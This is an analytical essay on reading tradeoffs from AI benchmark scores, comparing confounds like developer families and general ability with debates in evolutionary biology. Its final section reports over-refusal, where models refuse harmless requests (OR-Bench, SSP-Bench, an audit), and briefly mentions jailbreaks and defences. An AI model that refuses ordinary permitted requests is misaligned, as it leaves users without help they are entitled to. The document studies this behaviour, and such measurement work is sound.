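Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and miss a tradeoff because all the models in their sample sit at the same point on it. A well-documented case comes from research on image classifiers, which compared accuracy on data from the same source as the training images with accuracy on unfamiliar data, such as photographs from new locations.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and found that a model's accuracy on data like its training data usually correlated closely with its accuracy on data from a different distribution. For 1,060 models trained on a standard set of small images and tested on a later recreation of it, a straight line accounted for 99.5 per cent of the variation after the scales were stretched near 0 and 100 per cent. Models built with old and new methods fell on the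 same line, as did models that differed in size, amount of training data and training time.

They also reported exceptions. On a dataset of wildlife photographs, models first trained on a large general image collection followed a different line from models trained from scratch, so a single trend would have described neither group. On Camelyon17, a dataset for detecting tumours in tissue samples, the linear trend did not hold. Models with 95 per cent accuracy on images from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50 per cent, which is chance, to 95 per cent on images from a new hospital.

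A later large study by Florian Wenzel and colleagues found various patterns across datasets, but no case where in-distribution (ID) accuracy rose as out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy fell, or the reverse. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) suspected that the study found no such case because of the models it used. They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 that differed only in their random starting point. They retrained the last layer of each with ten further random seeds and for one to ten passes through the data, making 1,000 models.

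Within nearly every one of the ten groups, models with higher accuracy on familiar hospitals had lower accuracy on the new one, and the number of training passes accounted for most of this pattern. The inverse relation became obvious when Teney and colleagues added 24,000 models trained with a method that pushes each copy to rely on different features of the image. When they kept only those of the 1,000 ordinary models that were trained for ten passes and plotted all ten groups together, the relation disappeared. The remaining models formed a vertical streak, with similar accuracy on familiar hospitals and widely varying accuracy on the new one, much as in the earlier study.

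That comparison is persuasive because the same models produced both charts. Fixing the training time removed the variable that moved models along the tradeoff, and pooling the groups added unrelated differences. Comparing many architectures may not help, because training can give networks with different designs the same biases. Choosing each model for its accuracy on familiar data makes matters worse, because it discards models that have somewhat lower accuracy on that data but better results elsewhere.

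Miller and colleagues found straight lines on most of their datasets, even when they varied training time. The results of Teney and colleagues don't overturn this finding, because whether the two accuracies rise together or trade off may depend on the data. An image background that helps a model at one hospital may mislead it at another, so a model that relies on the background gains accuracy at the first and loses it at the second. When the setting changes only mildly, few features reverse in this way and both accuracies improve together. Besides Camelyon17, Teney and colleagues found inverse relations to some extent on four of five other datasets.

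The tradeoff on Camelyon17 was also specific to one training recipe, not a limit on all known recipes. Other researchers had beaten the experiment's best models on both accuracies by building knowledge of the task into training.

### The same dispute in biology

Evolutionary biologists have argued about relatedness and tradeoffs for much longer. In 1985 Joseph Felsenstein objected to studies that treated species as independent data points, because closely related species inherit most of their traits from a common ancestor. According to Arcadia Science, a biology research company, some reviewers found his paper too nihilistic. They wanted a simple method that worked without a family tree, and he refused to offer one.

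The issue arose again with a method that infers tradeoffs from the shape species form when their traits are plotted. *The geometry of the Pareto front in biological phenotype space* (Sheftel, Shoval and colleagues, 2013) sets out the theory. Suppose an animal must perform several tasks, each task has one ideal body shape, and performance falls with distance from that ideal. Natural selection should then remove any species that another could beat at every task. With two tasks, the surviving species lie on a line between the two ideal shapes, and with three they fill a triangle. Biologists can therefore fit a triangle to the data and study the species at its corners for clues to the tasks. Sheftel and colleagues fitted a triangle with slightly curved sides to the wing shape and body mass of 108 bat species.

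AI researchers usually measure performance on the tasks directly, so they don't have to guess what the tasks are. But both fields infer a tradeoff from the pattern among related survivors.

Related species can form a triangle without any tradeoff. Sun and Zhang (2021), in *Rampant False Detection of Adaptive Phenotypic Optimization by ParTI-Based Pareto Front Inference*, ran 100 simulations, each with 100 species whose traits drifted at random along a family tree, without adaptation. ParTI, the standard software for finding Pareto fronts, reported a significant front in 75 of the simulations. When all the species were equally related, it reported none. In simulations of a single species with three partly separate populations, it found false fronts more than 95 per cent of the time. Mikami and Iwasaki (2021), in *The flipping t‐ratio test*, independently found a serious defect in the software's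 significance test and proposed a replacement that accounts for ancestry.

Adler, Tendler and colleagues, from the group that developed the method, called these criticisms "baseless" in their reply, *Controls for Phylogeny and Robust Analysis in Pareto Task Inference*. That is too strong, because they also concede that the original test ignored ancestry, and they introduce a better one. The original test shuffled traits among all species and checked whether the real data fitted a triangle better than the shuffled data did. The new test, SibSwap, swaps traits only between siblings on the family tree. If ancestry alone produced the triangle, the triangle will survive this shuffling and the test will not count it as significant.

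Two published triangles passed the stricter test, one for ammonite shells (p = 0.012) and one for mammal size and lifespan (p = 0.024). Sun and Zhang's simulated populations no longer showed a significant front under a related test that shuffles only within groups. Adler and colleagues also showed that Mikami and Iwasaki's replacement test was a poor standard of comparison, because it created species with impossible traits and triangles that were on average 13 times too large. So the critics were right about the original test, but at least some of its findings remain significant under a stricter one.

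The best evidence in the reply comes from two mass extinctions. One left only five groups of ammonites alive and the other left only two, yet each time the survivors' descendants filled statistically the same triangle. This evidence doesn't depend on a shuffling test. Comparable evidence for AI would be several developers with unconnected training recipes whose models all fell on the same line.

Biologists still use both the method and the correction. *Tetrapod sperm length evolution in relation to body mass* applied SibSwap to a family tree with 1,345 tips, and repeated the test with groups of relatives that split at different times, from 355 million to 20 million years ago. *ParTIpy* (Schäfer, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to datasets of millions of cells.

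### Remedies with only a few families

AI researchers can borrow these corrections, but they have far fewer independent lineages to work with. The most direct correction is to compare models within families by subtracting each developer's average from its models' scores. This removes the effect of anything a developer does to all its models alike. In the invented table of three developers, it changes the correlation from −0.8 to +1.

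Removing the differences between families effectively loses one observation for every family after the first. The remaining correlation must be stronger than about 0.40 to be significant with 32 models in eight families, and stronger than 0.81 with ten models in five pairs. Shuffling scores between siblings does no better with so few models, because five pairs allow only 32 arrangements and the smallest possible p-value is about 3 per cent. Siblings also tend to have similar scores, so benchmark noise makes up more of the difference between them than it does between unrelated models.

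Even a clear trend within model families can mislead. Models in a family usually differ in size or release date, and a larger or newer model may be better at everything, so two skills can rise together even if they compete. The slope between coding and reasoning scores may also differ across developers, and then a single average slope describes none of them well.

Researchers can also leave out one developer at a time and recalculate the correlation. This can show whether a result depends on one company's models, but it can't detect confounding that involves all the developers. In the invented table, the correlation is −0.54 without P, −0.86 without Q and −0.54 without R. It is negative each time, even though the correlation within every family is positive.

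Resampling whole families gives a more realistic margin of error than resampling single models. The researcher draws developers at random with replacement, includes all of their models, recalculates the correlation and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results then reflects differences between developers. Eight families allow 6,435 distinct samples, but three allow only ten, and one draw in nine consists of the same developer three times. Margins based on so few families also tend to be too narrow.

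All these remedies assume that the researcher knows which models are related. Grouping by company misses links created by distillation and shared data. Trees inferred from outputs may help, but a correction can fail even with a tree. *A robust, sensitive phylogenetic method enables gene-level metagenomic analyses*, a study of microbes, found false-positive rates of up to nearly 75 per cent in simulations that ignored ancestry. The standard correction fixed this in the simulations but still produced too many false positives for a real trait from ocean samples, probably because real traits don't always drift as the correction assumes.

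The number of developers limits how strong the evidence for a tradeoff can be, whatever statistical method is used. Suppose a researcher studies five leading developers and finds a negative trend within each one's models. If no tradeoff existed and each trend were equally likely to go either way, all five would point the same way 1 time in 16. Adding a sixth developer with an independent recipe would lower that to 1 in 32, but adding twenty more models from the first five would leave it unchanged. A better option for researchers who can train models themselves is to start from one model, change one part of the recipe at a time and measure both skills after each change.

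## Does rising general ability hide tradeoffs between skills?

Newer and larger models tend to be better at nearly everything, so two skills can compete for a developer's resources and still rise together across the models on the market. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, so most pairs rank models similarly. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds.

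Epoch also warns that these figures depend on which models each benchmark covers. Some pairs of benchmarks have only a few models in common, and a sample that spans many years will show higher correlations. One benchmark in the set covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, and almost any test would rank those two the same way. Another covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those of other benchmarks.

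The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures general ability by combining many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. A study that covers two years of frontier models therefore mixes models that differ by nearly 30 points in general ability, and a tradeoff between two skills would have to be very large to be visible despite that difference.

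### How a bigger budget hides competition

Biologists had the same problem with animals. An animal that spends more energy on eggs should have less left for its own survival, yet field studies often found that the individuals that bred most also survived best. In 1986 Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong explained this with a simple model in which animals differ both in how much food they acquire and in how they divide it between breeding and survival. An animal that acquires more food can do more of both.

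In the AI version, a developer has a budget R of computing power, data and staff time. It spends a share a on coding and the rest on mathematics:

coding = R × a
mathematics = R × (1 − a)

Suppose model P has a budget of 100 and its developer spends 60 per cent on coding and the rest on mathematics, so P ends up with 60 in coding and 40 in mathematics. Model Q has a budget of 160, of which 45 per cent goes to coding, so it gets 72 and 88. Q is better at both, even though its developer gave coding a smaller share. But the two skills still compete for Q's budget. If its developer had spent 60 per cent on coding, Q would have 96 in coding and 64 in mathematics.

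The same thing happens in larger samples. Suppose that developers spend 40, 50 or 60 per cent of their budgets on coding, with each share equally common at every budget size. The correlation between the two skills then depends on how much the budgets differ.

| Budgets in the sample | Correlation between coding and mathematics |
|---|---|
| 100 only | −1 |
| 90, 100 and 110 | −0.60 |
| 50, 100 and 150 | +0.69 |

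In all three samples, one more unit of coding costs exactly one unit of mathematics at a fixed budget. If budgets and shares are independent and the average share is one half, the covariance of the two skills is

σ²/4 − v(μ² + σ²)

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the budgets and v is the variance of the shares. Roughly speaking, the correlation is positive when budgets vary more, in proportion to their average, than shares do. Studying only the best models has the opposite effect, because it narrows the range of budgets and lets differences in allocation dominate.

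This model assumes that coding and mathematics compete, so it doesn't show that they do. The correlation would also be positive if they did not compete. So a positive correlation across frontier models is weak evidence against a tradeoff at a fixed budget, and no evidence for one.

The assumption that the two skills add up to a fixed total may well be wrong, since the same training can improve both. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a controlled comparison of two versions of DeepSeek's V2.5 model, one trained on short worked solutions and the other on solutions generated with the help of the company's reasoning model, R1. The second version scored higher on a programming test (37.4 against 31.1) and on a mathematics test (83.2 against 74.6). However, its answers to the mathematics problems were almost twice as long on average, so they took more computation to generate, and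 a chart of coding against mathematics would leave that out.

### What remains after general ability

Researchers can try to separate general ability from everything else with principal component analysis, which summarises a large table of scores in a few numbers. The first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across models. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

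If two tests have equal spread and a correlation of 0.7, the first principal component is the sum of the two scores and accounts for 85 per cent of the variation. The second is their difference and accounts for the other 15 per cent.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied the method to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half of the variation. The weights that Epoch lists for it are all positive and fairly similar, from 0.30 for the science questions of GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of expert-level mathematics. This is the general ability factor, the one dimension on which models mostly differ. (Many scores were missing, and Epoch filled the gaps using the five most similar cases, which may have made the data look somewhat more orderly than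 they are.)

The second component was much smaller, and Epoch found it borderline significant when compared with components from random data of the same shape. Its largest positive weights were on agentic tasks, in which a model operates a computer or carries out a long series of steps. Two vision benchmarks had negative weights (−0.35 and −0.28), as did the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). A colleague of the analyst recognised the pattern as that of Claude, Anthropic's model family. Epoch named the component "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

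The method would produce a contrast like the one between agentic skill and vision and mathematics whether or not any skills conflict, so the contrast doesn't show that agentic skill comes at the expense of the other two. The second component must be uncorrelated with the first, so the products of their weights on each benchmark must add up to zero. If all the weights in the first component are positive, some of those in the second must be negative. In the example with two tests, the second component is coding minus mathematics, whatever the reason for the remaining differences. If a developer improved a model by 20 points in coding and 10 in mathematics, the model would move towards coding on this component, even though it had become better at both.

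A negative weight on mathematics therefore means that Claude models were weaker at mathematics than expected from their general ability. It reflects Anthropic's emphasis relative to other developers, but doesn't show what Anthropic would have lost by working harder on mathematics. The evidence about mathematics is also thin, since only one of the seven benchmarks with the largest weights tested mathematics.

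Subtracting general ability directly can create a spurious tradeoff in a similar way. Suppose a researcher subtracts each model's average over k benchmarks from each of its scores. Each model's remainders then add up to zero, so a model that is above its own average on one test must be below it on at least one other. If the remainders would otherwise be unrelated and equally variable, the subtraction gives every pair a correlation of −1/(k − 1). This is −1 with two benchmarks and −0.11 with ten, but only −0.03 with the 39 benchmarks that Epoch's index used at the time. It is safer to estimate general ability from benchmarks other than the two under study.

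### Why do scores rise together?

Epoch offers two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, many separate abilities each take their own work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay to improve all of those abilities.

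Each has some historical support. AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go but could do nothing else. Early large language models, however, beat specialised systems at many language tasks after training only to predict the next word of fairly uncurated web text.

If the deep explanation is entirely right, skills don't trade off against each other. Under the contingent explanation, they compete only for shares of the budget, as in the biologists' model, and a developer with enough money can improve all of them. Neither explanation implies that being good at one skill makes a network worse at another.

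Epoch takes Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, but not conclusive, because training on specialised tasks might also generalise well. A better test would be an uncontaminated benchmark of an unusual skill. If models had never been trained for the skill and their scores still followed the general factor, that would favour the deep explanation. But outsiders don't know what data models were trained on, so they can't tell which skills are unusual.

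The general factor may also mostly reflect model size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed a large public leaderboard and found that the dominant factor appeared to be a proxy for model scale. A statistical model that accounted for scale separately had no such dominant factor and fitted the data better. This is compatible with a deep world in which larger networks have more of the underlying ability, and with the biologists' model if scale is part of the budget. Either way, a researcher who wants to see how developers allocate their resources should compare models of similar scale.

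### Did Claude stay weak at mathematics?

If agentic coding and mathematics really conflicted, Anthropic would have had to give up some of its models' strength in coding to fix their weakness in mathematics. Later models allow a rough test of this.

Epoch now publishes separate versions of its index for mathematics and software engineering. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160. Each version has the same overall scale, so the indices can't show whether mathematics is improving faster than software engineering across the industry, though they can show that one developer's models have moved from scoring below their general index in a domain to scoring above it.

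Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) found that Claude's strength in software engineering and weakness in mathematics had both lasted through most generations. But the gap in mathematics seemed to be narrowing. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both had mathematics indices within one point of their general index, while their advantage in software engineering remained.

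The raw scores changed much more. Epoch's page for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, lists a score of 5 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, compared with 20 per cent for an OpenAI model from the previous month. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5* reports that by mid-2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 88 per cent on that tier and GPT-5.5 about 75. Fable 5 was also strong at coding. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Fable 5 scored 161 on Epoch's software engineering index, ahead of Opus 4.8 and level with Opus 5. Its general index was also 161, so by this measure Anthropic's model was no longer a software specialist.

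In September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Barry and Lee) compared the two companies' newest models and again found a difference in emphasis. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a record mathematics index of 170 but scored 164 for software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. If we compare only these two models, coding and mathematics appear to trade off. But Astra's software engineering score was also higher than the 161 of Fable 5, which had been Anthropic's best model a few months earlier. The developers still have different priorities, and so far both skills have kept rising.

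FrontierMath can't settle much more about the leading models, because the best score on its hardest tier is now 100 per cent.

### Coding and science in 34 models

The most ambitious attempt to read tradeoffs from public scores is by Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, who paired coding scores from SWE-bench Verified with science scores from GPQA Diamond for 34 models from 10 developers. The models came out between 2024 and March 2026. The two scores had a correlation of +0.72, and the best-fitting line was

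science = 0.513 × coding + 46.4

Amin treats a model's distance above or below this line as a sign of what its developer emphasised. A model above the line is "reasoning-rich" and one below it is "coding-rich".

That description is reasonable, but Amin goes much further. The slope of science against coding within each developer's models ranged from 1.15 for Google to 0.23 for DeepSeek, and Amin takes this slope as a measure of how good the developer's training recipe is. Amin also argues that shifts caused by pre-training are permanent while those caused by post-training are reversible, and that the line marks a boundary between phases, like the one between ice and water.

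Three of the scores appear to be wrong, and much of this argument depends on them. Amin lists science scores of 66.2 for DeepSeek-V2.5 and 75.9 for DeepSeek-V3, but the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives those as the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a different test. It lists their GPQA Diamond scores as 41.3 and 59.1. Amin also gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 a science score of 74.1, but Anthropic's system card reports 89.9.

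With the corrected scores, DeepSeek's slope rises from 0.23 to about 0.67. The corrections also remove Amin's main example of a permanent shift. In the published scores, DeepSeek's models went from 11.2 points above the line to 4.7 below it over four releases, but in the corrected scores they started 13.7 points below the line and ended 4.7 below. Even without the corrections, the next DeepSeek model in Amin's table, V4 Pro, was back above the line by 2.3 points, which is hard to reconcile with a permanent shift.

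The example of a reversible shift has the same problem. Amin describes Sonnet 4.6, at 13.1 points below the line, as Anthropic's deepest excursion towards coding, followed by a recovery with Opus 4.6. With the system card's score, Sonnet 4.6 is 2.7 points above the line, so there is no excursion towards coding.

Google's slope of 1.15 is fragile for a different reason. It comes from only five models, and without the oldest, Gemini 2.0 Flash, it falls to 0.57. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the five-model slope is about 0.05 to 2.3, so the data do not show that Google turns coding gains into science gains more efficiently than DeepSeek. Amin acknowledges that the slopes come from only 4 to 10 models per developer and may change.

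Amin uses GPT-5.4 at two settings as evidence that extra computation when answering shifts a model's emphasis. The model's science score rose from 84.2 to 92.0, but the table gives the same coding score, 77.2, for both settings. Either coding didn't improve, or the table uses a single coding result twice. Neither possibility shows that the extra computation reduced the model's coding ability.

The evidence for phases is weaker still. Amin's next boundary, between science and instruction-following, is based on four models, and Amin calls it preliminary. Opus 4.6 is "at the boundary" because it scored 94.0 per cent on instruction-following against a threshold of 94.1. The equivalent rule for coding and science puts a model that scores 80 per cent in coding in the "cooperative" phase if it scores above 64 per cent in science. Of the 34 models, 33 meet this rule for their own coding scores. But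 we can't tell from one pair of scores whether improving a model's coding would help or harm its science.

Amin reports two tests of how well the line predicts new data, and neither is demanding. When Amin left out each of four developers in turn and predicted its models' science scores from their coding scores, the average error was 9.2 points. Guessing the average science score of the other developers' models, without using coding scores, would have given an error of about 10.5 points. Five later models also fell within the predicted range, but at a coding score of 80 that range runs from 71 to 104 on a test with a maximum score of 100.

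The headline correlation is more robust. Correcting the three scores raises it from 0.72 to about 0.85, so the errors had made coding and science look less closely related than they are. It is still unclear how much of the correlation comes from release date, since newer models tend to be better at both skills because they benefit from more computation and better methods.

To adjust for release date, a researcher can predict each score from the date and correlate what is left over. In the corrected data, the correlation with release date is about 0.91 for coding and 0.78 for science, and the adjustment reduces the correlation between the two skills from 0.85 to about 0.5. On Amin's published scores, it falls from 0.72 to about 0.2, which could easily occur by chance even among 34 unrelated models. The correlation is also lower among the 18 newest models, all released within about eight months,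 at 0.64 in the corrected data.

Among models of the same age, those that score higher in coding still tend to score higher in science, although release date accounts for much of the overall pattern. But models of the same age can have very different budgets. The 18 newest include Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model that scored 73.3 in coding and 71.0 in science, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 80.6 and 94.3. So even comparing models of the same age doesn't show whether coding and science trade off at a fixed budget.

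## Do models that refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones?

Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones can conflict more directly than coding and science, which compete only for a developer's budget, if they compete at all. A model asked about poisons has to answer or decline without knowing whether the user is a novelist or a murderer, so a developer who makes the model more cautious makes it more likely to refuse both.

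Two studies report that existing models that refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones, with rank correlations above 0.8. A third reports no relation. A simple model of refusal shows how studies can get such different results even if every developer faces the same tradeoff.

### A threshold for suspicion

Suppose an AI model gives each request a suspicion score and refuses every request that scores above some threshold. Harmful requests score higher on average than harmless ones, but the scores overlap. A question about popular shoplifting methods may come from a thief or from a shopkeeper.

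Assume that the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the harmful average is d standard deviations above the harmless one. Here d measures discrimination, or how well the model tells the two kinds of request apart. The model refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests when its threshold is 1.645 standard deviations below the harmful average. Its over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that it refuses, is then Φ(1.645 − d), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

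The table gives the over-refusal rate for different values of d and different levels of caution.

| Discrimination (d) | Refuses 80% of harmful requests | Refuses 95% | Refuses 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 74% | 91% |
| 2 | 12% | 36% | 63% |
| 3 | 2% | 9% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |

A developer can move a model from left to right in this table with a few sentences of instructions. Moving it down is harder, because the model has to get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but the gains are large. A model with d = 4 that refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests still refuses fewer harmless ones than a model with d = 2 that refuses only 80 per cent of harmful requests.

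Models in a real population differ both in their thresholds for refusing and in how well they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. If they differed only in their thresholds, the models that refuse more harmful requests would always refuse more harmless ones too. If they differed only in how well they distinguish the two kinds of request, and each model's threshold were halfway between its averages for harmful and harmless requests, the models that refuse more harmful requests would refuse fewer harmless ones.

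Let c be the distance from the halfway point up to a model's actual threshold. The average harmful request then scores d/2 − c relative to the threshold, and the average harmless one scores −d/2 − c. These two numbers determine the refusal rates. If c and d vary independently across models, the correlation between the two numbers is

(variance of c − ¼ variance of d)/(variance of c + ¼ variance of d)

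This has the same form as the formula for selection effects. The correlation is +0.6 if c and d have the same standard deviation, zero if d's standard deviation is twice c's, and −0.38 if it is three times c's.

Even in the population with zero correlation, every model would refuse more harmless requests if its developer made it more cautious. So we can use the correlation across models to infer whether developers have differed more in caution or in how well their models distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but not whether any one developer faces a tradeoff.

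### Strong correlations in OR-Bench and SSP-Bench

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025) built *OR-Bench*, the best-known large test of over-refusal. They had Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model with few safety restrictions, write harmful prompts and then rewrite each one as five prompts that sound dangerous but are not. Three other models voted on whether each result was safe, which left 80,000 harmless prompts. For a quicker and harder test, Cui and colleagues took about 1,000 of these that at least three leading models had refused, and added 600 harmful prompts for comparison.

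The 32 models tested on these two smaller sets came from eight families and mostly dated from 2023 and 2024. Models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the hard harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. At the extremes, Claude 2.1 refused every harmful prompt and 99.8 per cent of the harmless ones, while Llama 3.1 70B refused 70 per cent of the harmful prompts and 3 per cent of the harmless ones.

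Cui and colleagues conclude that most models "simply trade over-refusal for safety". Their scores support this for some models but not others. The last column below gives the d that the threshold model implies for each pair of rates.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Hard harmless prompts refused | Implied d |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | 94.7% | 57.4% | 1.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | 92.1% | 38.4% | 1.7 |
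| GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024 | 62.1% | 12.7% | 1.4 |
| GPT-4 preview, January 2024 | 93.0% | 12.1% | 2.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 99.7% | 96.0% | 1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.7% | 37.7% | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.0% | 3.0% | 2.4 |

Over three releases of GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI cut over-refusal from 57 to 13 per cent, but the model also answered far more harmful prompts. Its implied discrimination, or ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, hardly changed, which is consistent with a higher threshold for refusing. GPT-4 preview then dominated the last of these releases, refusing about as few harmless prompts and 31 percentage points more of the harmful ones. Meta's models changed similarly, with mainly a higher threshold in Llama 3 and much better discrimination in Llama 3.1. Models therefore differed widely in discrimination despite the rank correlation of 0.89 between the two refusal rates.

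The study also contains a better test of the tradeoff than its headline correlation. Cui and colleagues gave four models a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's request) telling them to be both helpful and safe. All four then refused more of both kinds of prompt. For the last GPT-3.5 Turbo, refusals rose by about 35 points on harmful prompts and about 55 on harmless ones, so its implied d stayed at about 1.4. For Mistral Large, they rose by about 20 points on harmful prompts and only about 10 on harmless ones. Since only the instructions changed, differences between developers can't explain these results.

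Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get round safety training. When several defences against them were applied to two of the models, most blocked more attacks but also more harmless prompts.

In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) found nearly the same relation in newer models. They worried that models had already seen the prompts in public tests, so they generated new ones, favouring those on which a panel of models disagreed. The final test had 1,768 harmful prompts, based on documented AI incidents, and 684 harmless ones, based mostly on Wikipedia. Across models, the rank correlation between safety and over-refusal was 0.836.

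The text doesn't make clear how many models this figure covers. The paper lists 24, but it also mentions 190 pairwise comparisons, the number of pairs among 20 models. The correlation calculated from the scores of all 24 is about 0.77. Without the four Gemma 3 models it is 0.836, so the published figure almost certainly describes the other 20.

The four missing models are among the clearest exceptions to the tradeoff. They gave safe responses to between 84 and 94 per cent of harmful prompts and refused less than 4 per cent of harmless ones. (The exception may be partly an error. One table in the paper gives Gemma 3 27B a safety score of 85.5 per cent, and another gives it 13.5.)

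Shared training recipes also affect this correlation. The five models from Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 family all score 98.6 to 99.1 per cent on safety and refuse 16 to 21 per cent of harmless prompts. Across the other 19 models, the correlation falls to about 0.63. The sample is also less representative of the frontier than it appears from its labels, because "GPT-5" is GPT-5 mini and "Claude-4.5" is Claude Haiku 4.5, both smaller and cheaper than their developers' best models.

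Some models in this sample also do better than others on one measure without doing worse on the other. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku were about equally safe, at 99.4 and 99.3 per cent, but gpt-oss-120b refused 13 per cent of harmless prompts while Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 32 per cent.

### An audit that found no relation

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models on four benchmarks, including OR-Bench. Another language model classified each response as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. They then compared how often each model refused harmless prompts with how often it gave unsafe answers to harmful ones. If there were a tradeoff, models that refuse more harmless prompts should give fewer unsafe answers, making the correlation negative, but it was only −0.03.

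Al Hasan and Biswas call this their most fundamental result and describe the two failures as "effectively orthogonal", or unrelated. But with 21 models, Fisher's interval runs from −0.46 to 0.41, so the result is compatible with a moderate tradeoff, though not with one as strong as the one in OR-Bench.

The correlation also depends heavily on one model. Airavata, a 7-billion-parameter model from India, refused 41 per cent of harmless prompts, while no other model refused more than about 11 per cent. It still gave unsafe answers to 12 per cent of harmful ones. Across all 22 models in the paper's full results, the correlation on OR-Bench is −0.02, but without Airavata it is −0.38. A rank correlation, which limits the influence of extreme scores, is about −0.31 with every model included. Neither of these last two correlations rules out zero, but both point towards a tradeoff, so the data are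 better described as showing a weak relation than no relation.

Airavata is a good example of poor discrimination. Making a model refuse more often won't make it safe if it refuses the wrong requests.

Between versions 1.5 and 2 of Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model, unsafe answers fell from 4.3 to 0.3 per cent and over-refusal rose from 0.9 to 2.9 per cent, as would happen if the model had a lower threshold for treating requests as suspicious. In version 2.5, over-refusal fell back to 0.8 per cent, while unsafe answers stayed rare at 0.2 per cent. Over-refusal similarly fell from 11.1 to 3.7 per cent between versions 3 and 3.1 of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama, with no clear change in unsafe answers.

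### Why do the studies disagree?

One possible explanation is how Cui and colleagues chose their hard prompts. They kept prompts that leading models had refused, then measured how often models, including some of those used in the selection, refused them. This greatly inflates over-refusal rates. Claude 3 Opus refused 91 per cent of the hard prompts but only 9 per cent of all 80,000 prompts.

Selecting hard prompts does not seem to have created the correlation. Cui and colleagues also report refusal rates on the full set of harmless prompts for 20 of the models, and the rank correlation between those rates and refusals of harmful prompts is about 0.88, almost the same as with the hard prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas used the full set too, so the choice of harmless prompts can't explain much of the gap between the two studies.

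Another possibility is that some of the "harmless" prompts are harmful. A cautious model that rightly refuses them would score higher on both kinds of refusal. Cui and colleagues estimate that about 1.8 per cent of the prompts that passed their panel are harmful. The share is probably higher among the hard prompts, since models refuse harmful prompts more often. Some of the prompts labelled harmless are at least debatable, such as a request for ways to make street art "while avoiding legal consequences".

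The results also depend on which models are on the panel. Cui and colleagues left out Claude 3 Opus because it classified many more prompts as harmful, agreeing with Llama 3 70B on only 56 per cent of prompts. With a stricter panel, some of Claude's refusals would have counted as correct. Gemini 1.5 Pro was on the panel, yet it refused 88 per cent of the hard prompts that the panel had classified as harmless.

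The definition of safety probably matters more. OR-Bench measures refusals on both harmful and harmless prompts, so a general tendency to refuse raises both rates. In the audit, a model can respond to a harmful prompt with a warning or a correction and still count as safe. The two measures give very different results even for the same model on OR-Bench's harmful prompts. Cui and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B answered 9 per cent of them, while Al Hasan and Biswas found unsafe content in only 0.5 per cent of its responses. For Qwen 1.5 7B, the figures are 15 and 4.3 per cent.

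Deniz and colleagues found that changing the definition can produce an essentially unrelated ranking. They compared SSP-Bench with an older leaderboard that averages nine safety tests. Seven of the tests measure whether models resist harmful prompts, and together they ranked models much as SSP-Bench did, with a Kendall correlation (another measure of agreement between rankings) of 0.67. The other two scan a model's output for harmful language, and their combined ranking had a correlation of −0.12 with SSP-Bench, which is within the range of chance. The average of all nine had essentially no relation to SSP-Bench.

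But the definition can't be the whole explanation. Like the audit, SSP-Bench counts a safe answer to a harmful prompt as safe, and it still found a strong relation.

The judging was less reliable in the audit. When Al Hasan and Biswas compared two judge models, the over-refusal rates correlated at 0.99, but the rates of unsafe answers correlated at only 0.36. If we treat these figures as reliabilities, noise would shrink a true correlation of −0.89 to about −0.53, which would still usually be detectable with 21 models.

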